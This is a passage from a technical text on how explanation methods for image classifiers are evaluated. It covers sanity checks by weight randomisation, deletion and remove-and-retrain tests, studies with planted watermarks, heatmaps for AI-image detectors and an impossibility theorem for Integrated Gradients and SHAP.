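The weight test can also give a bad map a good score. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, noticed that it ranked methods very differently from an ablation test. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each photograph with blurred patches, and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) did much better than plain gradients, gradient times input and IG in this ablation test, but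 worse in the weight test.

Part of the explanation is noise. One factor in SSIM is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the score. A method that ignored the network and returned fresh noise each time would therefore get a nearly perfect result. Gradients of ReLU networks resemble noise, which helps them in this test for a reason unrelated to faithfulness.

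Randomising from the top also leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to a patch of lake, the layers above them can't either, so a faithful map gives the lake a score near zero both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues kept the layers of VGG-16 up to layer 12 and randomised the rest. The LRP maps still highlighted the outline of a fish and the features of a face, but not the lake or the grass.

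Strong activations also tend to stay important. Suppose two groups of units are the same size, but the values in one are ten times as large, and random normal weights connect both groups to the next layer. When the large values make a positive contribution, the small ones match or exceed it at most about 3% of the time. Random weights change the output, but the same parts of the image still contribute most to it.

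In networks with skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged, randomising a layer may hardly affect the output. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the logits for the 1,000 labels remained strongly correlated with their old values. The LRP map barely changed either, which was correct given how similar the output was.

Five of the paper's six authors helped to create LRP, one of the methods that benefit from this argument. The disagreement between the two tests also doesn't show which one is wrong. Binder and colleagues admit that blurring patches produces partly implausible images, so their ablation test is imperfect too. But the mathematical argument about noise and surviving layers doesn't depend on the ablation results.

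They conclude that the test can show whether randomisation has any effect on a map, but should not be used to rank methods that pass. The strongest part of the original finding still holds. The guided backpropagation map of the bone X-ray stayed the same even when every layer was random, so trained lower layers cannot explain that result.

### Revised tests

Hedström and colleagues (2023) proposed two repairs to the test in *Sanity Checks Revisited*. One, the "smooth" version, averages the maps of many slightly noisy copies of the input before comparing them, which reduces the advantage of noisy methods. But SmoothGrad also averages gradients over noisy copies, so applying this version to a plain gradient method tests SmoothGrad's maps rather than the method's own.

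Their "efficient" version randomises the whole network at once and, instead of comparing maps, measures how much the map's complexity rises. Complexity here means entropy, which is higher when the scores are more varied and disordered. A method that always returned noise would show no rise, so it would no longer score well. Randomising everything at once also avoids the problem of surviving lower layers. However, the test would miss a map that moved from the espresso to the baboon without becoming more complex.

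Hedström and colleagues report that both versions make the test more reliable. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) presents the revised tests again and notes that the original test is widely used and can affect which methods researchers accept. Hedström and colleagues accept that a map should respond to the weights and revise only how to measure the response.

### What a pass means

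Failing the test is evidence against a method, provided that randomisation changed how the network treats the image. Passing is much weaker evidence for the method, because a map can depend on the weights and still misrepresent what the network does with them. For example, a map of noise generated from the weights would change whenever the weights did.

The weight test can show that a method is sensitive to the network's parameters, but papers that introduce new methods sometimes draw stronger conclusions from it. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) applies the test to a wavelet-based method on ResNet-18 and concludes from the falling correlation only that the method is sensitive to the parameters. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a newer type of image model and takes the low similarity to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", which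 doesn't follow. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both tests to models that locate objects as well as naming them.

### Conductance under the same test

Adebayo and colleagues didn't test conductance, but its formula gives some idea of what would happen. Randomising the layers above a hidden unit replaces the gradient in the formula but doesn't affect the change in the unit's value. If those layers are linear, the result resembles IG on the random linear model. The signs would become random, but units whose values moved far from the baseline would still tend to get the largest absolute scores.

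Randomising the layers below filter 757 would stop it responding to meerkats and to anything else it responded to before, so comparing its old and new scores would mean little. A fair test could randomise only the layers above it and compare signed scores.

Breaking down a filter's conductance by pixel also involves multiplying by each pixel's difference from the baseline, so the photograph appears in these maps in the same way. Dhamdhere and colleagues used the maps to decide what filters respond to, and gave glare as one example. Glare is among the brightest things in a picture, so with a black baseline it gets close to the largest possible multiplier. The filter may well detect glare, but computing the same maps with random weights in the layers above it would show how much of the pattern comes from the photograph alone.

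## Deleting the highlighted pixels and retraining

Deleting the highlighted pixels is a more direct test of whether the network needs them than randomising the weights, which can show only that a map depends on what the network learned. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed two scores for this test, deletion and insertion, along with an attribution method, also called RISE, that repeatedly covers random parts of the picture and records the effect.

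### Deletion and insertion curves

The deletion test removes pixels in order of attribution, highest first, usually by painting them black or an average colour. It plots the model's probability for the label after each step. If the attribution map is right, the probability drops early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred picture and adds the pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better.

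Suppose a photograph of a meerkat consists of four equal patches (face, body, sand and sky), and two maps rank them differently. With made-up probabilities for "meerkat", the deletion test might go like this:

| Order of deletion | Intact | 1 deleted | 2 deleted | 3 deleted | 4 deleted | Area |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Map A: face, body, sand, sky | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
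| Map B: sand, face, body, sky | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.425 |

The area for map A is (0.9/2 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1/2) / 4 = 0.30. Map A scores better because it ranks the face first.

The insertion and deletion tests can favour different methods. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), RISE had the best insertion score on ImageNet, 0.50, against 0.28 for DeepLIFT and 0.27 for Integrated Gradients (IG). On deletion, where lower is better, RISE scored 0.044, behind IG at 0.029 and DeepLIFT at 0.014. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) explains that spread-out maps do better on insertion, which starts from a black image, while sharp maps do better on deletion, which starts from the real photograph. Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations on the same benchmarks reach incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful.

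A more serious problem for both tests is that the damage alone may lower the network's score. If a black square anywhere in the meerkat picture lowered the probability to 0.4, map B's curve would initially fall as steeply as map A's, even though the network hardly uses the sand. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) cites an example in which covering about 4% of a picture, in the order given by RISE, changed the network's label. This is evidence for RISE's ordering only if covering a different 4% would not also have changed the label.

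In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The damaged photographs still contained most of the information needed to name the object, but the original network couldn't use it.

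### Remove and retrain

Their answer was a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Train a network and compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the pixels with the average colour, starting with the highest scores.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
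4. Repeat for other shares. The lower the accuracy, the better the attribution method.

Hooker and colleagues ran this test with ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of bird species) and Food 101 (photographs of dishes), deleting 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels. They evaluated 18 estimators and also ran the reverse test, which keeps the top pixels and deletes the rest. This required 540 altered data sets, and they trained five networks on each, 2,700 in all.

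Several of the estimators combine the maps from 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad averages the maps, SmoothGrad-Squared squares the scores before averaging, and VarGrad takes their variance. For comparison, Hooker and colleagues deleted pixels chosen at random or by an edge detector, neither of which uses the network. The table gives the accuracy after deleting 90% of the pixels.

| Accuracy of the retrained network (%) | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
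| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing deleted | 76.68 | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random deletion | 63.53 | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Edge detector | 65.94 | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 | 80.87 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 59.76 | 75.69 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, on gradients | 11.09 | 12.40 | 8.34 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, on IG | 29.41 | 14.93 | 27.81 |
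| VarGrad, on gradients | 10.41 | 9.23 | 15.69 |

The three basic methods did worse than random deletion, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. Ordinary SmoothGrad did not help. When SmoothGrad with gradients was used to select 90% of the pixels for deletion from the bird photographs, a new network still reached 65.02% accuracy, almost the same as with intact photographs.

Calling the basic methods worse than random is a little too harsh. Guided backpropagation slightly beat random deletion on all three data sets when only 10% of the pixels were deleted. More importantly, the ranking used signed scores, so pixels that counted strongly against the label were deleted last, although the method had marked them as important. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores, the basic methods did slightly better than random, which is still a poor result. *Improving Feature Attribution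 through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also found that IG did badly in ROAR on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, despite satisfying completeness.

IG did much better on the reverse test, which keeps the highlighted pixels and deletes the rest. On ImageNet, networks trained on only IG's top 10% of pixels reached 70.38% accuracy, against 63.60% for a random 10%. On Birdsnap the figures were 62.64% and 37.24%. VarGrad on gradients, which did best at deletion on ImageNet, reached 53.38% on the reverse test with the same dataset, below random. Hooker and colleagues set this test aside because they found it separated the methods poorly, but a gap of 25 points on Birdsnap is hard to dismiss. Dhamdhere and colleagues' test of conductance, which trained a new classifier on a few selected filters, also kept the selected features rather than deleting them, so its good result might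 not carry over to deletion.

### What a retrained network measures

A retrained network is a different model from the one being explained. If the original recognises meerkats by the sand, a new network trained without the sand can learn to recognise the animal instead. Accuracy then stays high, so the test gives a bad score to a map that faithfully highlighted the sand.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the difference but argue that if accuracy drops, the deleted pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't drop, the pixels may have been redundant, in which case it should fall suddenly once enough pixels are deleted to remove every copy of the information. But a drop only shows that the pixels contained information about the label, which the original network may have ignored.

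Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, use an example with two pixels, each black or white at random, to prove that this can matter. The label is the colour of the first pixel. One network relies on the first pixel and another relies on the second, and each has a faithful map. For the second network, ROAR deletes the second pixel, and the new network predicts the label from the first, so the faithful map fails the test. A map that always highlights the first pixel gets a perfect score for both networks, although it contains no information about either.

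The same problem appears in the artificial data that Hooker and colleagues used to validate ROAR. Only four of the 16 features were informative about the label. The researchers deleted features according to what they considered the worst possible ranking, which put the other 12 first. Without retraining, the accuracy of a linear model fell quickly. With retraining, it stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and only the informative ones remained. They concluded that only ROAR had shown the ranking to be bad.

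However, all 16 features also share a noise term, which is much larger than the signal in the informative features. A linear model can use the other 12 features to estimate this noise and subtract it, in which case deleting them spoils its predictions. A model retrained without them can cancel the noise using the four informative features alone. ROAR therefore correctly finds that the 12 features aren't needed to predict the label, even though the original model relied on them.

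### The shape of the hole

The shape or position of the deleted area can reveal the label. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that classifies pictures by whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map highlights the object, so ROAR deletes it, but the retrained network can still classify the picture from the position of the deleted area. Accuracy doesn't drop, so ROAR gives the good map a poor score.

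They measured this on CIFAR-10 by training a network on the masks alone, which record which pixels to delete but contain no pixel values. Masks from SmoothGrad applied to IG gave an accuracy of almost 80%, against 85% for full images. Their analysis splits what a new network can learn from the altered images into three terms:

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

Here, I is mutual information (how much one quantity reveals about another), x′ is the altered image, C is the label and M is the mask. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is meant to measure. The second is the information in the shape of the mask. The third offsets the second, but it is zero if the mask can be recovered from the altered image, which is nearly always possible when every hole has the same colour.

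If the mask outlines the object, a new network can use the outline to recognise the object whether the highlighted pixels are kept or deleted. A random mask has no such outline. This difference probably explains much of IG's odd record in Hooker and colleagues' two tests.

The proposed repair, called ROAD for "remove and debias", makes the holes hard to see. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones, plus a little noise. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves for all of them together. Rong and colleagues then compared the rankings of eight attribution methods under different versions of the test:

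| Rank correlation between two versions of the test | Holes of one colour | Holes filled from neighbours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most important first or least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most important first or least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With or without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With or without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

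With holes of one colour, the ranking of four variants of IG changed completely with the order of deletion. SmoothGrad on IG ranked last when the most important pixels were deleted first, but ranked first when the least important were deleted first. With filled holes, it ranked first in both orders. The average colour in the holes may therefore explain much of SmoothGrad's poor result in the original ROAR experiments.

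ROAD skips retraining because it barely changed the rankings once the deleted pixels were filled in. This cut the time to test one method from 3,903 seconds to 33. More importantly, the test again evaluates the original network. But two tests can share a bias, so rankings that agree are not necessarily correct.

### A preference for blurry maps

Song and colleagues found such a bias in both ROAR and ROAD. They blurred attribution maps without using the network or the image, then ran the tests again. Blurring can't add information about the network to a map, by a theorem called the data processing inequality. Yet it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons across three image data sets, and the average ROAD result in 78 of 81.

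Blurring a map adds no new information, but it can make the map easier to use by removing noise from the ranking of the pixels. The improvement alone therefore doesn't prove that the tests are wrong, and some of the differences were small. The researchers' results for random deletion are stronger evidence against the tests. On photographs of birds, they deleted either scattered random pixels or one random rectangle of the same area, without using the network to choose either, and retrained. With half of each picture deleted, accuracy was 70.99% for scattered pixels and 28.15% for the rectangle.

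A network can guess a missing pixel from its neighbours, but not a missing region as large as a head. Among the attribution methods, smoother masks also went with lower accuracy, and a measure of smoothness accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy, depending on the data set and the share of pixels deleted. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed more scattered pixels. This difference may explain some of those two methods' large lead. Random rectangles would have been a much harder control to beat than random pixels.

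*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had reported a similar effect on CIFAR-10. Smoothing the maps from the paper's own method brought its ROAR result level with those of Grad-CAM and another method that produces smooth maps. Song and colleagues recommend keeping the tests but reporting the smoothness of the masks along with the scores.

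### Testing the tests

In the medical study of baselines, Geiger and colleagues checked their ablation tests with a map that should do well if the tests favor medically meaningful maps. To make it, they took IG with a black baseline and set every score outside the expert's mask to zero. This map was not consistently among the best, and its results depended on whether the deleted pixels were filled with the image's average brightness, the midpoint of its range or an average healthy scan. They suggest that the classifier may use information outside the mask, or that damage to the image may cause the drop in the classifier's confidence, but they couldn't separate these two explanations.

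Their decision not to rely on these tests makes sense if the goal is to find maps that a doctor would accept. The result is weaker evidence that the tests fail to measure faithfulness, because if the classifier uses something outside the mask, a map restricted to the mask is unfaithful and should score badly.

A fairer trial needs pictures in which the useful pixels are known. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, made such pictures to compare tests for class activation maps, such as those from Grad-CAM. They pasted six kinds of shape, such as filled and empty circles, onto busy backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Every class had the same mix of backgrounds, so a network could learn the label only from the shape. Four networks reached about 99% accuracy on new backgrounds. The researchers then ran ten attribution methods and checked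 how well the scores from each test tracked the similarity between the maps and the true shapes.

Average Drop, a widely used test, tracked the true shapes worst. It keeps the highlighted parts of the picture, darkens the rest and measures how much the model's confidence falls, so a map that highlights everything gets the best possible score. On ImageNet photographs, even a map with the value 0.5 at all but two pixels scored about as well as real maps. ROAD gave such trivial maps low scores and tracked the true shapes better. But ROAD uses only the ranking of the pixels by value, so its score stayed at 0.71 when Domeniconi and colleagues raised every value in a map to the power 1/8, which makes faint areas look strong.

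Their own test, ARCC, fell from 0.83 to 0.63. It combines ROAD with rewards for maps that are compact and for maps that stay similar when recomputed on the highlighted part alone. ARCC did best on the pasted shapes and about as well as ROAD on a second artificial data set, of cartoon birds. The reward for compactness suits pictures where only a small shape matters, but it would penalise a faithful map of a network that uses the whole scene. The true maps also mark the entire shape, though a network might need only a corner to recognise a triangle.

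On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, DeepLIFT had the highest ARCC score of the ten methods for the VGG11 network (0.54) and the lowest for Swin-Tiny (0.07). DeepLIFT may be much less faithful on Swin-Tiny, or ARCC may measure faithfulness less well on that network. ImageNet has no ground-truth attribution maps to show which is the case.

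## Photographs with watermarks the model did or did not learn to use

Researchers can plant a feature such as a watermark in photographs to get a known answer for checking attributions, which ImageNet lacks. One of the best-known successes of attribution involved a watermark that no researcher had planted. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues applied Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) to a model that distinguished horses from cars, and the resulting map highlighted a photographer's watermark. Because the watermark was more common in one class than the other, they concluded that the map had exposed a shortcut.

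Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, ask whether the map would highlight the watermark even if the model had not learned to use it. A bright logo with sharp edges stands out in almost any picture, and the map of a single model can't rule out that the watermark was highlighted for that reason alone.

### One watermark, three training sets

Clark and colleagues took 9,600 pictures of cats and dogs and made three training sets from them:

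- In the predictive set, a translucent logo with text covers part of 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures.
- In the balanced set, the same watermark is on half the pictures of each animal.
- In the clean set, no picture has a watermark.

They trained the same small network on each set. It had three convolutional layers of 64, 128 and 256 filters, followed by two fully connected layers. To average out chance, they used five random splits of the pictures and five starting points for each split. The table gives the probability that a network scores a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture. Guessing would give 50%.

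| Training set | Tested on predictive set (%) | Tested on balanced set (%) | Tested on clean set (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predictive | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| Clean | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

In the first row, the networks trained on the predictive set lost 13 points when the watermark stopped predicting the label, which shows that they had learned the shortcut. The networks trained on the balanced set did about equally well on all three.

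Clark and colleagues then computed attribution maps for each test picture with and without the watermark. They tested Integrated Gradients (IG), Gradient SHAP, two versions of LRP, and deconvolution, a close relative of guided backpropagation. Gradient SHAP averages gradients at random points between a baseline and the input, so with the single all-zero baseline used here it is roughly an estimate of IG. Their measure is the relative importance of the watermarked area:

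RIW = average |score| of the watermark's pixels / average |score| of all pixels

An RIW of 2 means that a pixel under the watermark gets twice as much credit as an average pixel. The table gives the mean RIW for cat pictures with the watermark. The results for dogs were similar but slightly lower.

| Method | Predictive set | Balanced set | Clean set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
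| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |

Without the watermark, the same area scored between 0.99 and 1.24. Clark and colleagues summarise the values with the watermark as about 2, which is only loosely accurate. For IG, the presence of the watermark explained 64% of the variation in RIW, while the choice of training set, predictive or balanced, explained only 2%. Every method assigned the watermark the most importance in the networks trained without any watermarks.

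### Did the networks react to the watermark?

Clark and colleagues conclude that the attributions are "largely independent of the actual model". This would follow if the watermark had no effect on the output of the networks trained on clean pictures. But a watermark can change a network's output even if none of its training pictures had one, and a high score for the watermark would then be correct.

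The obvious way to check whether a watermark affects a network is to compare the network's output for the same picture with and without it. Clark and colleagues used such pairs for the maps, but they don't report comparing the outputs. Their accuracy figures suggest that the networks trained on clean pictures did react to the watermark. Accuracy fell from 89.8% on clean pictures to 87.1% when half the pictures had a watermark, and to 84.7% when most of the watermarks were on dogs. The larger fall in the last case would make sense if the watermark tended to push these networks towards "cat". The results varied a good deal between networks, so it may have pushed some much more than others.

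Using the watermark may also have helped the networks trained on the balanced set. Suppose a network outputs p1 − p2, where p1 and p2 are the brightnesses of two pixels. The first pixel shows a dog's ear and has a brightness of 1, while the second is black background and has a brightness of 0. A watermark that adds 0.5 to both pixels leaves the output at 1. With a black baseline, the IG scores change from (1, 0) to (1.5, −0.5). The new scores are right for this network, because it uses the second pixel to subtract the watermark from the first. But RIW ignores signs, and the sum of the absolute scores doubles from 1 to 2.

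Statisticians call a feature like p2 a suppressor. It carries no information about the label, but it helps a model use a feature that does. Clark and colleagues argue that stopping a model from using a suppressor might make it worse. They expected suppression to raise the RIW of the balanced networks above that of the clean ones, but found the opposite. This counts against suppression as the main cause of the high scores, but it doesn't show that the scores were wrong.

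The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the maps don't depend on the model, but good evidence that they are a poor way to detect shortcuts. A developer who ranked the three kinds of network by how brightly the watermark appeared in their maps would suspect the networks trained without it.

### Edges and brightness

For comparison, Clark and colleagues applied a Laplace filter, an edge detector that measures how much each pixel differs from its four neighbours. The filter doesn't use the network, yet its mean RIW on the cat pictures was 1.79, close to the values for IG. This similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because any method that gives extra credit to the watermarked pixels, for whatever reason, will have an RIW above 1.

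They then repeated the experiment with inverted brightness values, so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks were about as accurate as before. But with Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, the watermark now lowered the RIW instead of raising it. With IG, it lowered the RIW for two of the three training sets and made no visible difference for the third. With Deconvolution and LRP-αβ, the watermark still raised the RIW.

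Clark and colleagues infer that most of the methods respond more to raw brightness than to edges. For IG and Gradient SHAP, the baseline probably explains much of the reversal. As in Kindermans and colleagues' test with shifted digits, the all-zero baseline changed from black to white, and a light watermark is far from black but close to white. LRP-ε has no baseline, but it behaves much like gradient times input, which also assigns little attribution to pixels with values near zero. A more carefully chosen baseline might help, but Clark and colleagues deliberately kept the default settings, as many users do.

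Their second study changed the lightness of whole pictures, using 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles with each pixel stored as hue, lightness and saturation. In the predictive set, they darkened half of the animal pictures and lightened half of the vehicle pictures. In the balanced set, they darkened a quarter of each class and lightened another quarter. Networks trained on the predictive set reached 96.8% on similar pictures, but only 64.3% when lightness was unrelated to the label.

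Clark and colleagues measured how much of the attribution went to the lightness values. Four of the five methods attributed more to lightness in lightened pictures and less in darkened ones, regardless of the training set. The all-zero baseline would tend to produce this result, since a lightened picture is further from zero. The fifth method, deconvolution, attributed more to lightness in both kinds of altered picture, but only in networks that had learned to use lightness, as a faithful method should. This is surprising because deconvolution is related to guided backpropagation, whose maps barely changed when researchers randomised the weights.

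The study tested one kind of network in each experiment. RIW also doesn't show whether the cat or dog got even more credit than the watermark.

### Making sure that the network uses the feature

In tests with planted features, a network may not use the planted feature even when it predicts the label perfectly. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, trained models whose features were meant to have a known order of importance, and found some attribution methods more prone to false positives than others. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, objected that such designs don't guarantee which features a model relies on. They trained a network on an earlier data set of dogs and birds in which the backgrounds matched the labels. The network was accurate on the backgrounds alone, on the animals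 alone and on both together, so there was no basis for treating the background as the only correct attribution.

To make the original content useless for predicting the label, they took photographs of two similar bird species and gave each photograph a new positive or negative label at random, with equal probability. They then altered only the photographs with the positive label. The alterations were a watermark, blur, a change in brightness, a shift in hue and pixel noise. A network that ignores the alteration can't be expected to get more than half of the labels right. Of 100 ResNet-34 networks, 70 reached an accuracy above 95%, so they must have relied on the alteration almost entirely.

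For each map, Zhou and colleagues computed the share of the attribution that fell in the altered area F:

Attr%(F) = Σ |sᵢ| over the pixels in F / Σ |sᵢ| over all pixels

The altered area's share of the attribution should be close to 100%, but none of the five methods (gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently came near that. SHAP did best. When the altered area covered 40% of the picture, it received 69% of SHAP's attribution on average, while a random map would give it 40%. Zhou and colleagues also looked at the networks during training. As accuracy rose, a network had to rely more on the alteration, but the alteration's share of the attribution rose steadily only in SHAP's maps, and only for watermarks.

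The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. In this test, the absence of a watermark was as good a reason for the negative label as its presence was for the positive one, so a faithful map should have highlighted the spot where the watermark would have been. A person looking at such a map might still not understand why a patch of plain sky mattered.

A target of 100% may be too strict for some alterations. To notice that a patch is unusually bright, a network may compare it with the surrounding pixels, and a faithful map would then credit those pixels too. This is less of a concern for watermarks, because a network can recognise them without looking at their surroundings.

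### A direct test of reliance

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, directly tested whether a model used a planted signal, which the watermark study did not do. They added the signal to pictures that the model did not assign to a given class, and called the proportion that it then assigned to that class the spurious score. They classed a model as "spurious" if the score was above 0.85 for one of the signals, and as "normal" if it was below 0.1 for every signal and class. A direct test is needed because you can't in general tell from an IG score how the output would respond to a change. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves this limit for a broad family of methods.

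They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then used the structural similarity index (SSIM) to compare the attribution maps with an ideal map that highlighted only the planted signal. The results for IG and the tag were:

| SSIM with a map of the tag alone | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
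| Spurious model | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Normal model | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |

On dogs, the map looked almost the same whether or not the model relied on the tag. This supports the practical conclusion of Clark and colleagues, using models that had passed a direct test. The test was imperfect because the tag could still have moved a normal model's logits without changing the label. On the hand X-rays, the gap between the two models was much larger, which shows that the map can depend on what the model uses.

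The planted blur was harder to detect with any of the four methods tested. Users who don't know what to look for may also never examine a picture that contains the signal. On hand X-rays without the tag, the IG maps of spurious and normal models had an SSIM of 0.35. Adebayo and colleagues take such values as a sign that the maps would not alert anyone. But 0.35 is only weak similarity by their own rule of thumb, and it's hard to interpret without knowing how similar the maps of two normal models are.

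They also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier. Without explanations, the median rating of a spurious model was 4. With SmoothGrad maps it was 3, even when participants had been warned about possible spurious signals. For a normal model, the median with SmoothGrad was 4. The maps may have raised some doubts, but they didn't lead people to reject the faulty model. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, from 2022, is more optimistic. Its full title says that some post-hoc explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations, and the paper proposes a measure for comparing how well different types of explanation do this.

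### Heatmaps for AI-made images

In the planted-feature tests, researchers know what they added. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) studied a case where the evidence is much less clear. They trained detectors to recognise AI-made photographs in online product reviews and asked whether a heatmap could support a detector's verdict if a customer appealed.

The study compared 15 attribution methods with three maps that don't use the detector: random noise, a blob in the centre of the picture and an edge map. The main test, a deletion test, blurred regions and recorded how far the detector's logit fell. A second test measured how much each map overlapped the area that an editing tool had been asked to change.

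| Map | Advantage over random, edited photographs | Advantage over random, generated photographs | Overlap with the edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blurring one patch at a time | 0.176 | 0.113 | 0.256 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.119 | 0.069 | 0.180 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.006 | −0.042 | 0.112 |
| Centre blob | 0.037 | −0.058 | 0.462 |
| Edge map | 0.015 | −0.037 | 0.380 |
| Random map | 0 | 0 | 0.170 |

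Of the 15 methods, 12 beat the random map by more than chance would explain on edited photographs, and 8 did so on fully generated ones. The centre blob and the edge map did not on either set. This is some evidence against the idea that attribution maps are little more than edge detection, since IG found regions that mattered to the detector and the edge map did not. But IG's overlap with the edits was barely better than random.

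The centre blob had nearly the highest overlap, because people tend to edit the middle of a picture. Kuturin and colleagues warn that the edited areas are only a rough ground truth. With one of the three image generators, a median of 34.5% of the changed area lay outside the intended region.

An earlier version of the detector called 96 of 100 edited photographs real, and no map of it did better than random on those photographs. In their appendix, Kuturin and colleagues describe this negative result as "a statement about this task, not about attribution in general". Their later results suggest that it applies even more narrowly, to the earlier detector, because most of the same methods succeeded on the same task once the detector responded to more of the edits.

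For the later results, Kuturin and colleagues removed regions only by blurring them, which favours methods that also use blur to find important regions. On the earlier detector, some methods had a disadvantage when regions were blurred but an advantage when they were filled with an average colour, although neither difference was clearly distinguishable from zero.

Kuturin and colleagues also cite a contrary result from object classification. Skliarov and colleagues (2025) found that several of the explanation methods they tested beat a random baseline, after correcting for the number of comparisons. Kuturin and colleagues suggest that objects are easier to explain because they are compact, whereas an image generator leaves traces across the whole picture. Objects also tend to be near the middle of a photograph, so a blob at the centre would be a harder baseline to beat than a random map.

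## Two models with the same attribution and opposite behaviour

Two models can get the same attribution and still respond in opposite ways to a small change in the input. Suppose each model has a single input t, the baseline is 0 and the input is 1:

- f(t) = t
- g(t) = 3t up to t = 0.5, and 2 − t after that

Between the baseline and the input, the output of model f rises steadily from 0 to 1, while the output of g rises from 0 to 1.5 at the halfway point and then falls to 1. With only one feature, completeness requires its score to equal the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, which is 1 for both models. Integrated Gradients (IG) computes this score by averaging the gradient between the two points. The gradient of f is 1 throughout, while that of g is 3 on the first half and −1 on the second, which also averages to 1.

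At the input, raising t slightly raises f but lowers g. If t were an applicant's savings and the output a loan score, both models would give savings the same attribution, but to get a higher score the applicant would need slightly more savings under f and slightly less under g.

Models can also behave identically near the input and have different scores. A model that equals t from t = 0.5 upwards but starts at −2 when t = 0 behaves exactly like f near the input, yet its score is 3. A model can also have a score of 0 while its output is changing at the input. For example, a model that rises from 0 at t = 0 to 1 at t = 0.5, then falls back to 0 at t = 1, has a slope of −2 at the input.

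### The theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that every method with two particular properties has this problem. The baseline can be a single input or a distribution of inputs.

- A method is complete if the scores of all features add up to f(x) − E[f(X)], where E[f(X)] is the average output over the baseline inputs.
- A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of its features, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_p(x_p), feature j gets the score it would get from f_j alone.

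IG and SHAP have both properties. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME don't.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading an attribution as a statistical test. A user wants to know how the output changes as feature j moves within a distance δ of its present value while the other features stay fixed. The user sees only the scores and chooses between two answers, such as "it rises" and "it falls". The choice may involve randomness.

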